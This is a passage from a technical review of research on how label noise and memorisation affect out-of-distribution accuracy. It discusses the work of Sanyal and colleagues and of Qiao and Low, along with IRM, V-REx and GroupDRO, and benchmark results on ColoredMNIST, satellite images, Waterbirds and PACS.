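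Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. By default, they used 300 training examples and flipped 20% of the labels. They trained a logistic regression classifier with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero, so k is the number of nonzero weights. As the noise rate rose, the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights, as the theory requires.

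For the OOD test, the simulation shifted the nuisance features by an average of 0.25, only about 0.8 of a feature's standard deviation, each against the sign of its weight. With clean training labels, ID accuracy ranged from roughly 93% to 96% and OOD accuracy from 90% to 94%, and the two rose together. With 20% label noise, ID accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 70%, while OOD accuracy stayed between about 50% and 52% and fell as ID accuracy rose. The positive relation weakened gradually as the noise rate rose through 5%, 10% and 15%.

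In this simulation, the noisy models lost nearly all their useful OOD accuracy, falling almost to the 50% floor. That drop was much larger than the differences behind the reversed ranking, which were less than two percentage points.

The reversal also depends on what differs between the models. Sanyal and colleagues identify training set size as the main cause, because more examples help the classifier learn the signal but also give it more wrong labels to memorise. When they varied the strength of the penalty instead, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, even with noisy labels. A developer tuning only the penalty on this data could therefore use ID accuracy to choose between models.

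One of the paper's checks on the theory compares the OOD error with the share of positively classified examples whose score is below the threshold in C3. The two nearly coincide, but the simulated shift has very little randomness (a variance of 0.001) and takes its direction from the model's own weights. A positive prediction therefore flips almost exactly when the score is below 0.25 times the sum of the nuisance weights' sizes. The agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that real shifts behave this way.

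In a more informative experiment, Sanyal and colleagues varied the angle between the average shift and the direction exactly opposite to the weights. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy were positively related at every angle. With noisy labels, they were inversely related at angles below 45°, and the relation became positive as the angle approached 90°. Label noise can therefore reverse the relation even when the shift isn't exactly opposite to the weights, as long as it opposes them substantially.

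### ColoredMNIST at four noise rates

Sanyal and colleagues began their image experiments with a version of ColoredMNIST. They trained small three-layer networks, 16 to 2,048 units wide, until the networks fitted every training label. The training data came from two domains with colour–label correlations of 0.35 and 0.7. The test set had a correlation of 0.1 and clean labels. The ranges below come from the axes of the published plots, so they are approximate.

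| Noise rate η | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Level gap, mid-range | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6–95.2% | 85–88% | 8 points | Positive |
| 0.15 | 84–87% | 53.4–55.2% | 31 points | Positive |
| 0.20 | 82.5–85.5% | 46.4–48.8% | 36 points | Inverse |
| 0.25 | 79.5–82.5% | 40.5–43.5% | 39 points | Inverse |

Most of the loss in OOD accuracy occurs before the ranking reverses. At a noise rate of 15%, the networks score over 30 points lower OOD than with clean training, but models with higher ID accuracy still have higher OOD accuracy. A test for rank reversal alone would therefore miss this loss. Between 15% and 20%, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy changes sign, while the accuracy gap widens by only about five points.

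Memorisation may not be the whole cause. The colour follows the noisy label in the paper's description, as it does in the original dataset, so colour becomes more predictive of that label relative to shape as η rises, even without memorisation. The experiment has no comparison in which the colour follows the clean label.

The OOD accuracies support the same conclusion. The two classes are about equally common, so a network that had only learned irrelevant detail would drift towards 50% accuracy. At η = 0.25 the networks score about 42%, which is worse than guessing, so they must be using something that points to the wrong answer, most likely colour.

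### Satellite images

The larger experiment used fMoW-CS, a set of satellite images in which the region of the world predicts the label. Sanyal and colleagues kept five classes and paired each with a region: military facilities with Asia, smokestacks with Europe, places of worship with Africa, recreational facilities with the Americas, and single-unit housing with Oceania. The pairing held for 90% of the training images. The OOD images came from the ordinary FMoW-WILDS test set, whose images were taken later and lack the artificial pairing.

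They then gave each training label a 50% chance of being corrupted and fine-tuned about 400 models. The models used five standard network designs, already trained on ImageNet, and varied in width, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For comparison, the study includes models trained on clean labels and models that had not fitted all the noisy labels because they stopped training early, were narrower or had stronger regularisation. The ranges are again approximate readings from the plots.

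| Training labels | Fits every label? | Region predicts label? | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% noise | Yes | Yes | 45–75% | 40–46% | Inverse |
| Clean | Yes | Yes | 80–92% | 51–60% | Positive |
| 50% noise | No | Yes | 60–80% | 36–54% | Positive, but weaker |
| 50% noise | Not stated | No | Not stated | Not stated | Almost none |

This is better evidence for memorisation than ColoredMNIST provides. The pairing selects images by region and class, and the noise appears to be added separately, so the region shouldn't reveal which labels are wrong. With clean labels, the relation stays positive despite the strong link between region and class. It also stays positive with noisy labels if the model doesn't fit all of them. It becomes inverse only when noise, a spurious correlation and interpolation occur together.

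However, the comparison between the two noisy groups was not randomised. Models that are stopped early or have fewer units differ from the others in several ways, any of which could affect OOD accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues themselves conjecture that training on noisy labels contributes to the effect even before a model fits them all, and that the effect is strongest at interpolation.

The inverse relation is also fairly shallow. Among the interpolating models, ID accuracy varies by about 30 points and OOD accuracy by about six. Choosing the best ID model from this group could lower OOD accuracy by a few points, and even a much larger ID advantage would not improve it. Unlike on ColoredMNIST, noise isn't the main source of the level gap here, because the gap is already about 30 points for the models with clean labels. Among the noisy interpolating models, it grows from almost nothing at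 the lowest ID accuracies to around 35 points at the highest.

### Whether natural shifts oppose a model's weights

Theorem 1 states sufficient conditions but doesn't show that they are common, and C2 is the most doubtful of them. Sanyal and colleagues defend it by arguing that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights, and that even a slight misalignment is enough. This defence holds only if γ stays constant as the number of nuisance features grows.

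γ is smaller when the shift is in a random direction. If each of k nuisance features moves by 0.5 with a random sign, most of the movements cancel, so γ is typically about 0.5/√k in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. With 200 features and weights of 0.1, the average fall in the score is about 0.7 instead of 10. With the earlier values of τ, M and σ, Γ can't exceed roughly 0.125 however many features there are, so the guaranteed error never rises above about 12%, even for examples with scores close to zero.

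The angle experiment leads to the same conclusion. In 299 dimensions, a random direction is usually within a few degrees of perpendicular to the weights, and at those angles the simulated relation was positive even with noisy labels. A 45° angle is practically impossible to reach by chance. The simulation does to each model what Miller and colleagues said an adversary could do to break the linear trend they reported. The two theories are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is over which kind of shift a deployed model will encounter.

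A natural shift is unlikely to systematically oppose the weights a model gives to pure nuisance features. Whether the model gives a positive or negative weight to some detail of sensor grain depends on which training images were mislabelled. A new camera may change the grain, but that change is unrelated to which images had wrong labels.

Spurious features are different because the training data lead every model to weight them in the same direction. If most smokestacks in the training set are in Europe, models learn to treat European landscapes as evidence for smokestacks. When that correlation weakens or reverses, all of the models do worse, especially those that relied on it most. This would explain why the relation on the satellite images almost vanished, but did not reverse, when region and label were not linked. Memorised noise seems able to destroy the usual relation by itself, but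 the reversal on these images also needed a spurious correlation.

Sanyal and colleagues connect the two kinds of feature in another way. Networks tend to learn simple spurious features before complex signal features. Once a network relies on the region to recognise a smokestack, the finer visual details of the smokestack itself have little effect on its decision. These details then act as extra nuisance features, which the network can use to memorise wrong labels. That would bring the image results closer to the theorem. But the image experiments measure accuracy, not which features the networks use, so they can't distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that noise makes networks rely more on the region.

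The high noise rate is another reason for caution. Half the labels on the satellite images were subject to corruption, more than in even the worst CIFAR-10N annotations. The networks could still learn from such labels, because if half were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over the other four classes, the right label would still be four times as common as any wrong one. But the study has no satellite results at 10% or 20% noise, which is the range for many real datasets. The relation does reverse on ColoredMNIST at 20%, but in that dataset the colour follows the noisy label.

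The inverse relations that Teney and colleagues and Salaudeen and colleagues found on existing datasets suggest that a reversal can occur without added label noise. In the Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen also calls it problematic to assume that better ID performance predicts better OOD performance on a collapsed-lung dataset. These findings limit how far the satellite result generalises. A spurious correlation without added noise did not reverse the ranking there, but it may do so elsewhere. Natural label errors could still have contributed to the inverse relations in the other datasets.

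Sanyal and colleagues presented their work at an AI safety workshop in July 2024 and published it in 2025 in the proceedings of AISTATS, a statistics and machine learning conference. Later papers have cited the result more often than they have tested it. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), for example, mentions the inverse relation among earlier findings on noisy labels under distribution shift. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the evidence from natural images still comes from a single satellite dataset with five classes and artificial label errors.

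## The view that label errors favour spurious features

In Sanyal and colleagues' satellite experiment, label noise may simply have made the networks rely more on the region of the world, but accuracy scores alone could not show whether it did. Qiao and Low had already proposed a reason to expect label noise to have this effect. In their theory, memorising wrong labels requires extra weight, and gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights.

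### Why each memorised example has a cost

When a linear model has more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit every label. Gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the weights with the smallest sum of squares that still give every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its recorded label. The square root of that sum is the norm, so this tendency is called the minimum-norm bias.

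Memorising an example increases the norm of the model's weights. In high dimensions, the nuisance features of any two examples are nearly perpendicular vectors. The model can therefore memorise one example by adding a multiple of its nuisance vector to the weights, which hardly changes the scores of the others. If the vector has squared length L, adding 1/L times the vector raises the example's score by 1 and the squared norm by 1/L. Memorising 20 examples adds about 20/L. Qiao and Low write C for the average increase in squared norm per memorised example.

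### Counting the exceptions

The theory compares two classifiers that both fit every training label. One uses the invariant features and memorises whatever they get wrong, and the other does the same with the spurious features. Here γ is the share of training examples whose spurious feature agrees with the true label. (It has nothing to do with the γ in Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, which measured how strongly a shift opposes the weights.)

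Qiao and Low assume that the invariant features classify clean data perfectly. With n examples and a noise rate of η, the invariant classifier therefore has to memorise only the ηn wrong labels. The spurious feature disagrees with the recorded label either when it disagrees with the true label and the label is right, or when it agrees with the true label and the label is wrong. The spurious classifier has to memorise n[(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη] examples, which is more by

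n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

This is n times the lead that shape had over colour in the version of ColoredMNIST where colour follows the clean label. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the numbers are:

| Noise rate η | Invariant classifier memorises | Spurious classifier memorises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2 |

The two features agree on the 990 majority examples, so both classifiers have to memorise the same wrong labels there, and only the ten minority examples affect the comparison. With clean labels, all ten favour the invariant classifier. At 25% noise, about 2.5 of them have a wrong label that matches the spurious feature, which halves the invariant classifier's advantage from 10 examples to about 5 (7.5 minus 2.5).

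The spurious classifier can still have the smaller norm if its feature needs less weight. Theorem 4.2 gives the condition:

‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

The left side of the condition contains the squared weights that each classifier puts on its own main features, excluding the nuisance features. If the condition holds, the invariant classifier very probably has the larger total norm, so training tends to favour the spurious one. Suppose the invariant features need as much extra squared weight as memorising seven examples does. With clean labels, the invariant classifier still has the smaller norm, because it memorises ten fewer examples. At 15% noise the two norms are equal, and at 25% the spurious classifier has the smaller norm.

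The change would barely affect ID test scores. On clean ID data, the invariant rule scores 100% and the spurious rule 99%. If the test labels also contain 25% noise, the scores are 75% and 74.5%. On clean minority examples alone, they are 100% and 0%. The count therefore implies a very large level gap for the spurious rule, with almost no warning of it in the ID scores. It does not imply rank reversal, because the invariant rule stays slightly ahead on ID data at any noise rate below 50%.

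### A simulation and a gap in the argument

Qiao and Low simulated this setting with 1,000 training examples, five invariant features, five spurious ones and 3,000 nuisance features, again with γ = 0.99. With clean labels, logistic regression classified the minority groups almost perfectly. As the noise rate rose to 25%, its error on those groups rose much faster than its error on the majority groups. But the minority error stayed below 50%, whereas a rule using only spurious features would get nearly every minority example wrong. The trained model was evidently using both kinds of feature, and Qiao and Low acknowledge that a classifier that does so can have a smaller norm than one that uses only invariant or only spurious features.

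The theorem is less secure as an explanation of this result, because it treats the weight gap on the left as if it did not depend on η. A minimum-norm model puts less weight on a feature that agrees with fewer labels, so noise changes both sides. The simplest case has an exact solution. Let each classifier have one main feature that is always +b or −b, where b can differ between the two, and let the nuisance vectors be exactly perpendicular. If a share p of the labels disagrees with the feature, the smallest squared norm that fits every label is

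n/L − (n/L)²(1 − 2p)² / (1/b² + n/L)

The factor 1 − 2p is 1 − 2η for the invariant feature and (2γ − 1)(1 − 2η) for the spurious one. Noise therefore multiplies the difference between the two squared norms by (1 − 2η)². This reduces the difference to a quarter at 25% noise but never changes its sign, so the classifier with the smaller norm under clean labels also has the smaller norm under noisy ones.

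In the simulation, Qiao and Low found that the spurious classifier tended to have the smaller norm once they added noise. This is puzzling because the two sets of features have the same size and spread, so by the reasoning above the invariant classifier should have the smaller norm at every noise rate below 50%. Their models had a small penalty on the weights, which may have kept them from reaching the true minimum-norm fit.

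Label noise can reduce accuracy most on minority examples even if the model's relative reliance on the two features stays the same. Suppose a model gives weights of 0.7 to an invariant feature and 0.3 to a spurious one, each equal to +1 or −1. Majority examples, where the features agree, score 1.0, and minority examples, where they disagree, score 0.4. If 25% noise halves both weights, the scores fall to 0.5 and 0.2. The nuisance weights used for memorising also scatter the scores of new examples. If that scatter has a standard deviation of 0.25, the model misclassifies about 2% of majority examples and 21% of minority examples. Qiao and Low's plots show the decision boundary tilting towards the spurious feature as noise rises, so reliance on it probably increased too, though the number of memorised examples does not fully explain why.

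### How IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO respond to wrong labels

Domain generalisation (DG) methods use training data from several known domains to learn a classifier for an unseen one. Qiao and Low argue that some of these methods resist memorisation, although they were not designed for noisy labels.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. That goal is hard to optimise directly, so researchers normally use a substitute called IRMv1, which minimises

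Σ_e [ R_e(wφ) + λ(∂R_e/∂w)² ], with the derivative taken at w = 1

R_e is the average loss in domain e, φ is the model's score, and w is a dummy multiplier. The penalty is positive when scaling all the scores in a domain slightly up or down would reduce the loss there. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong and a model predicts from the digit's shape with 75% confidence. Its confidence matches its accuracy in every domain, so the penalty is zero. A model that predicts from colour would need 90% confidence in one ColoredMNIST training set and 80% in the other, so the penalty can't be zero in both.

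To see what the penalty does to memorising, Qiao and Low consider a single example with label 1. Its IRMv1 gradient is the ordinary ERM gradient multiplied by

α(φ) = 1 + 2λφ[σ(φ) + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ)) − 1]

where σ(φ) = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)) is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. When α is negative, the update reverses and makes the model less confident in that label. With λ = 100, the values are:

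| Score φ | Probability of the recorded label | Coefficient α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | −25 |
| 1 | 73% | −13.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 37 |

The reversal begins when the probability passes about 50.3% and ends at about 78%. Above that, the coefficient is positive again and soon becomes large, so training pushes the prediction further towards certainty. The penalty therefore hinders memorising within this range but does not cap confidence. Qiao and Low conjecture that only patterns shared by most of the data get past this range. The single-example calculation is a simplification, because the real penalty averages over a domain before squaring. It resists fitting a wrong label only while higher confidence would reduce the domain's average loss.

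If the penalty works as an obstacle, the point at which it is switched on during training should matter, and some evidence suggests it does. According to *Fishr*, the original ColoredMNIST experiment used a penalty weight of about 91,000 after a warm-up of 190 iterations, both chosen by a random search over 50 trials. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reports that the original version worked on ColoredMNIST only when the penalty was switched on at roughly 200 to 300 steps. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, removed this sensitivity.

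V-REx adds a penalty of λ times the variance of the loss across domains. This multiplies each domain's gradient by a coefficient proportional to 1 + 2λ(R_e − R̄), where R_e is the domain's loss and R̄ is the average loss. With λ = 100 and losses of 0.40 and 0.42 in two domains, the coefficients are −1 and 3, so training pushes the loss up in the first domain and down faster in the second. This would counteract memorising that lowers the loss in one domain at a time, but not memorising that happens at the same pace in both.

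GroupDRO minimises the highest loss among the training domains. Concentrating on the domain with the highest loss slows memorising in the short run. But GroupDRO does not penalise memorising, so once a network has learned the general patterns, it can reduce that loss further by memorising wrong labels.

### ColoredMNIST after 5,000 and 20,000 steps

Qiao and Low tested these methods on ColoredMNIST with small convolutional networks, alongside ERM and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels. The table gives OOD accuracy after 5,000 steps. The last column gives Qiao and Low's measure of memorisation, the share of mislabelled training examples for which the network reproduced the wrong label.

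| Method | η = 0 | η = 10% | η = 15% | η = 25% | Wrong labels reproduced at η = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1% | 77.8% | 63.1% | 39.5% | 74.5% |
| Mixup | 97.3% | 82.3% | 66.4% | 24.7% | 77.7% |
| GroupDRO | 97.3% | 84.5% | 74.9% | 48.3% | 54.5% |
| V-REx | 96.7% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| IRM | 96.8% | 86.5% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 26.8% |

With clean labels, the methods were practically tied. At 25% noise, IRM led ERM by almost 34 points, though its result was unstable, with a standard error of 9.1 points over three trials. The more wrong labels a method reproduced, the lower its accuracy was.

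GroupDRO was well ahead of ERM at this stage. When Qiao and Low extended training to 20,000 steps, GroupDRO memorised the noisy labels, as ERM and Mixup did, while IRM and V-REx still avoided severe memorisation. Yet memorising every label would have satisfied the penalties in both IRM and V-REx, because all domains would have had the same loss of zero. This is good evidence that the path of training matters. The GroupDRO result also fits an earlier finding that the method works well only with strong regularisation, such as early stopping.

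Only some DG methods resisted the noise. With 25% of labels wrong, CORAL, which matches the mean and variance of features across domains, scored 37.2%, and Fish, which aligns the domains' gradients, scored 37.7%, both slightly below ERM. Fishr, which penalises differences in gradient variance, scored 67.6%, well above ERM.

The experiment is harder to interpret because Qiao and Low chose hyperparameters using validation data from the test distribution. The scores therefore measure what each method can achieve when a developer already has labelled OOD data, which a developer relying on ID accuracy does not have.

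The other is the order in which noise and colour are added to the dataset. In the theory, noise is added after the spurious feature, but the paper also says that colour alone gives 85% training accuracy. At 25% noise, that is true only if colour follows the noisy label. In that case, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does once η exceeds 15%, so memorisation isn't needed to explain ERM's failure at 25%. The measure of memorisation would also be unreliable, because a network that used only colour would reproduce 85% of the wrong labels without memorising any images.

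The results at 10% noise are stronger evidence that limited data has an effect. Shape predicts the training labels better than colour in either order at this noise level, yet ERM's accuracy drops from 97.1% to 77.8%. Even if the test labels also contained 10% noise, the network trained on clean data would still score about 88%.

Resisting noise is also different from finding invariant features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that IRMv1 failed on variants of ColoredMNIST, most clearly where colour, not the digit, is the invariant feature. Qiao and Low themselves found no clear advantage for IRM or V-REx on real images, and *Noise-Aware Generalization* reports that label noise makes DG methods less effective.

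### Earlier accounts of spurious learning

The idea that models favour features that reduce memorisation predates Qiao and Low's paper. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. They gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training label had worst-group errors above 60%, even though average accuracy improved with size.

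Their theory also compares norms, but the noise is in the invariant feature instead of the labels. If that feature is centred on +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, it has the wrong sign in 16% of examples. A model using it has to memorise a fixed share of the whole dataset, whereas a model using a much cleaner spurious feature has to memorise only the minority groups. The theorem covers cases where at most one in 2,001 examples belongs to a minority group. In a dataset of 200,100 examples, a model using the spurious feature could have to memorise 100 examples, compared with about 32,000 for a model using the invariant feature.

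Sagawa and colleagues describe a much stronger incentive to use the spurious feature, because in their setting the spurious classifier memorises fewer examples. Under Qiao and Low's uniform label noise, the spurious classifier always memorises more examples and can be favoured only if its main feature needs less weight. The original ColoredMNIST resembles the setting of Sagawa and colleagues. At 25% label noise, a shape classifier has to memorise 250 of every 1,000 training images, while a colour classifier has to memorise only 150.

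Models can learn spurious features even without noise in the labels or the invariant features. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks in which a simple linear rule on the invariant features classifies every example correctly. In one experiment on MNIST digits, they strengthened the correlation between the class and an added two-valued feature during training, then fully reversed it at test time. The max-margin classifier, which is the minimum-norm solution up to scale, lost more OOD accuracy as the training correlation grew. They trace such failures to a geometric and a statistical imbalance that spurious correlations create in the data. Qiao and Low suggest that label noise makes the geometric imbalance worse.

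Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate the role of memorisation using a linear model. The model learns the spurious feature first because it is larger than the invariant one. If the inputs contain no example-specific detail, the model later comes to rely on the invariant feature, because only that feature can fit the remaining minority examples. With enough such detail, the model instead memorises those examples and keeps predicting from the spurious feature. The memorised examples are all correctly labelled, so on this account label noise adds to a problem that already exists wherever a model can memorise exceptions.

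### Whether the assumptions hold

Qiao and Low's theory requires the invariant features to separate the classes perfectly before noise is added. They consider this less restrictive than it sounds, because an image that lacks the necessary information can be treated as having a noisy label. This works for the count only if such errors are spread evenly, but some images lack more information than others, so the errors are instance-dependent. Qiao and Low accept that their analogy does not cover every case.

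The theorem requires that spurious features need less weight than invariant ones, which is plausible for colour in ColoredMNIST. In the model of Bayat and colleagues, a spurious feature five times as large as the invariant one needs a fifth of the weight to produce the same score, and so a twenty-fifth of the squared norm. The requirement is doubtful for CelebA. Qiao and Low point out that gender may be harder to learn from a photograph than hair colour, in which case this condition may fail however noisy the labels are. In a deep network, the features also change during training, so there is no agreed way to measure the two norms in advance.

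The count depends most on the assumption that noise is uniform. Because the majority examples cancel out, the η in n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) is the noise rate in the minority groups. With uniform noise below 50%, the difference can shrink but can't become negative. Jo and colleagues study concentrated noise, with rates of up to 60% in minority groups. In the case with ten minority examples, a 60% rate gives six of them a label that matches the spurious feature. The invariant classifier then has to memorise six examples and the spurious classifier only four, although just 0.6% of all labels are wrong.

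The same could happen in a real dataset. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, and its smallest group, which shows birds against the unexpected background, has only 56. If 29 of those were mislabelled, again 0.6% of the dataset, the background would match the recorded label in that group more often than the bird would. Jo and colleagues note that Waterbirds does contain mislabelled images, so under this theory it matters which groups those images are in, as well as how many there are.

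## The view that noise harms all methods alike: tests with added label errors

Qiao and Low added wrong labels to eight datasets of ordinary photographs and found that the noise lowered every method's scores by broadly similar amounts. ERM stayed close to the top, and IRM showed nothing like its lead of almost 34 points over ERM on ColoredMNIST at 25% label noise. This suggests that the ColoredMNIST lead did not come from a general resistance to wrong labels.

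### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

ERM was already hard to beat on clean labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test bed that gives every method the same datasets and tuning budget. Each method trains on all domains but one and is tested on the one left out, and each domain is left out in turn. In the standard set-up, each method gets 20 random hyperparameter settings, and the whole search runs three times. No DG method clearly beat ERM when both were tuned equally, so some of the gains in earlier papers probably came from tuning.

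The finding still partly holds in 2026. *Noise-Aware Generalization*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, compares ERM with two newer methods. SAGM steers training towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise it. ERM++ improves how ERM is trained, including by using stronger initial weights and averaging the weights during training. With no noise added, OOD accuracy on OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, is 65.6% for ERM, 69.1% for SAGM and 71.7% for ERM++. On TerraIncognita, which holds wildlife photographs from four camera sites, it is 46.3% for ERM, 51.3% for SAGM and 47.5% for ERM++.

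Plain ERM is therefore no longer the strongest baseline on these two datasets. But unlike IRM, neither of the newer methods penalises features that behave differently across domains. Their gains come from better ways of minimising the average loss, so the results depart less from DomainBed's finding than one would expect from the scores.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and online comments

Qiao and Low used DomainBed to compare ERM, Mixup, GroupDRO, IRM and V-REx at noise rates of 10% and 25%. In the image experiments, every method started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

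The subpopulation-shift tests used two versions each of Waterbirds and CelebA. In the plain versions, the four groups serve as four training domains and each training step draws equally from all of them, so even ERM benefits from knowing the groups. The versions marked "+" are closer to practice. They have two training domains, which split the majority images evenly and the minority images one third to two thirds. A further test used CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a small language model classifies as toxic or not. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

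| Dataset | ERM, no noise | ERM, 10% noise | ERM, 25% noise | All methods, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 61.4% | 48.8% | 56.9–61.9% |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 61.8–66.6% |
| CelebA | 88.1% | 63.1% | 50.2% | 59.3–63.1% |
| CelebA+ | 71.7% | 65.4% | 55.0% | 61.7–69.9% |
| CivilComments | 89.8% | 67.9% | 55.4% | 66.9–69.7% |
| CivilComments+ | 69.2% | 59.8% | 52.5% | 54.8–60.2% |

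At 10% noise, ERM loses about 25 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the other methods lose between 23 and 31. The order of the methods changes from one dataset to the next. V-REx has the best score on CelebA+ at 10% noise, 4.5 points ahead of ERM, and the worst at 25%. (The paper's two tables for CelebA assign the scores of Mixup, GroupDRO and IRM differently, but the range is the same in both.)

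Knowing the groups stops helping ERM at 10% label noise. With clean labels, ERM does 5.2 points better on Waterbirds than on Waterbirds+, and 16.4 points better on CelebA than on CelebA+. At 10% noise, it does 3.2 and 2.3 points worse. Repetition may be part of the reason, because drawing equally from the four Waterbirds groups shows the network each image in the smallest group (56 images) about 62 times as often as each image in the largest (3,498 images). Any wrong labels in the smallest group are repeated just as often. Consistent with this, at 25% noise ERM reproduced 58.4% of the wrong training labels on Waterbirds and 35.1% on Waterbirds+.

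### The fall in average accuracy

Qiao and Low's theory predicts that noise hurts minority groups most, because it makes the model rely more on the spurious feature. On the Waterbirds and CelebA images, however, noise hurt all groups. ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 91.9% to 63.6% at 10% noise and 50.3% at 25%. On CelebA it fell from 93.5% to 67.2% and then 52.3%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 5.2 to 1.5 points on Waterbirds and from 5.4 to 2.1 on CelebA.

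Both tasks have two classes, so 50% is what coin tosses would score. Memorising wrong labels should not take a model that low. Consider a classifier that finds the most similar training image and copies its label, mistakes included. If it is right with probability a when the labels are clean, then with noise it is right with probability

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

For a = 91.9%, this gives 83.5% at 10% noise and 71.0% at 25%. The networks scored about 20 percentage points below these values at both noise rates.

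The memorisation scores also give no sign that ERM had memorised wrong labels on Waterbirds at 10% noise. A two-class model that misclassifies 36.4% of new images would match about 36.4% of the wrong training labels without memorising any of them, and ERM matched 33.4%. The comparison is rough because the test set contains a larger share of minority images than the training set. Something else must have lowered the test scores, and Qiao and Low do not identify it.

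This weakens the comparison between methods on these datasets. At 25% noise, none of the methods works and most score about the same, at chance level, so the results can't show whether one resists noise better than another. The scores at 10% noise are more informative, but whatever lowered them may also have hidden real differences between methods.

### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

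Accuracy stays well above chance in the tests on domain shift. Besides OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, Qiao and Low used PACS, whose domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. The table gives OOD accuracy at 10% and 25% noise, averaged over the test domains.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Mean loss from 10% to 25% |
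|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.0 → 74.5% | 75.0 → 71.9% | 62.2 → 54.9% | 52.1 → 48.5% | 5.4 points |
| Mixup | 83.6 → 75.2% | 75.5 → 71.9% | 63.9 → 57.5% | 53.2 → 51.3% | 5.1 points |
| GroupDRO | 82.4 → 74.7% | 75.1 → 71.2% | 61.3 → 54.1% | 51.8 → 50.6% | 5.0 points |
| IRM | 80.4 → 71.0% | 74.6 → 70.3% | 61.2 → 53.9% | 48.3 → 44.4% | 6.2 points |
| V-REx | 81.4 → 73.5% | 75.0 → 71.8% | 60.6 → 53.0% | 48.3 → 48.9% | 4.5 points |

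These results are the best support for the view that noise harms all methods alike. The average losses differ by less than two points. In all eight comparisons, Mixup ranks first or ties for first and IRM ranks below ERM, though Mixup never leads ERM by more than 2.8 points. But the experiments have no noise-free runs, so they measure only the additional harm from raising the noise rate from 10% to 25%. The first 10% could have affected the methods less equally.

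Mixup's success here is surprising because it had the lowest score of all on ColoredMNIST at 25% noise. Qiao and Low tested four more methods on both ColoredMNIST and PACS, and across all nine, a method's score on one dataset does little to predict its score on the other. IB-IRM, the only one not yet described, adds a penalty to IRM that limits how much information the network keeps about its input.

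| Method | ColoredMNIST, 25% noise | PACS, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| IB-IRM | 71.3% | 67.8% |
| Fishr | 67.6% | 74.5% |
| V-REx | 57.8% | 73.5% |
| GroupDRO | 48.3% | 74.7% |
| ERM | 39.5% | 74.5% |
| Fish | 37.7% | 77.0% |
| CORAL | 37.2% | 75.9% |
| Mixup | 24.7% | 75.2% |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.86. Many of the differences on PACS are too small to mean much, but IRM and IB-IRM trail Fish by 6 and 9 points. One plausible reason is that IRM's penalty can discourage confident predictions whether the label is right or wrong. This stops the network from memorising on ColoredMNIST, but it may also slow the learning of useful detail on PACS. IRM's deficit on PACS comes mostly from the sketches, where it scores 56.4% against ERM's 69.3%. It beats ERM by 2.6 points on photographs, the domain closest to the ImageNet pretraining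 data.

### Qiao and Low's three explanations

Qiao and Low give three reasons why ERM might perform as well as IRM on real data. First, a pretrained network needs fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorise wrong labels, and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) also reduces memorisation. At 25% noise, ERM reproduced far fewer of the wrong labels on Waterbirds+ than on ColoredMNIST, partly because Qiao and Low used early stopping on Waterbirds but not on ColoredMNIST. Less memorisation could explain why IRM has no advantage on Waterbirds, but it makes the fall in every method's accuracy harder to understand.

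They also doubt that their theorem's condition, that spurious features need less weight than invariant ones, holds in real datasets such as CelebA.

Qiao and Low's remaining explanation is that the training domains are too similar. IRM and V-REx can recognise a spurious feature only if its relation to the label differs between domains. In ColoredMNIST, the share of images whose colour matches the label differs by 10 points between the two training domains. Qiao and Low put the corresponding difference below 2 points in Waterbirds+ and CelebA+. Their group sizes give about 0.6 points for CelebA+ but 3.2 for Waterbirds+, where the background is misleading in 3.4% of the images in one domain and 6.6% in the other.

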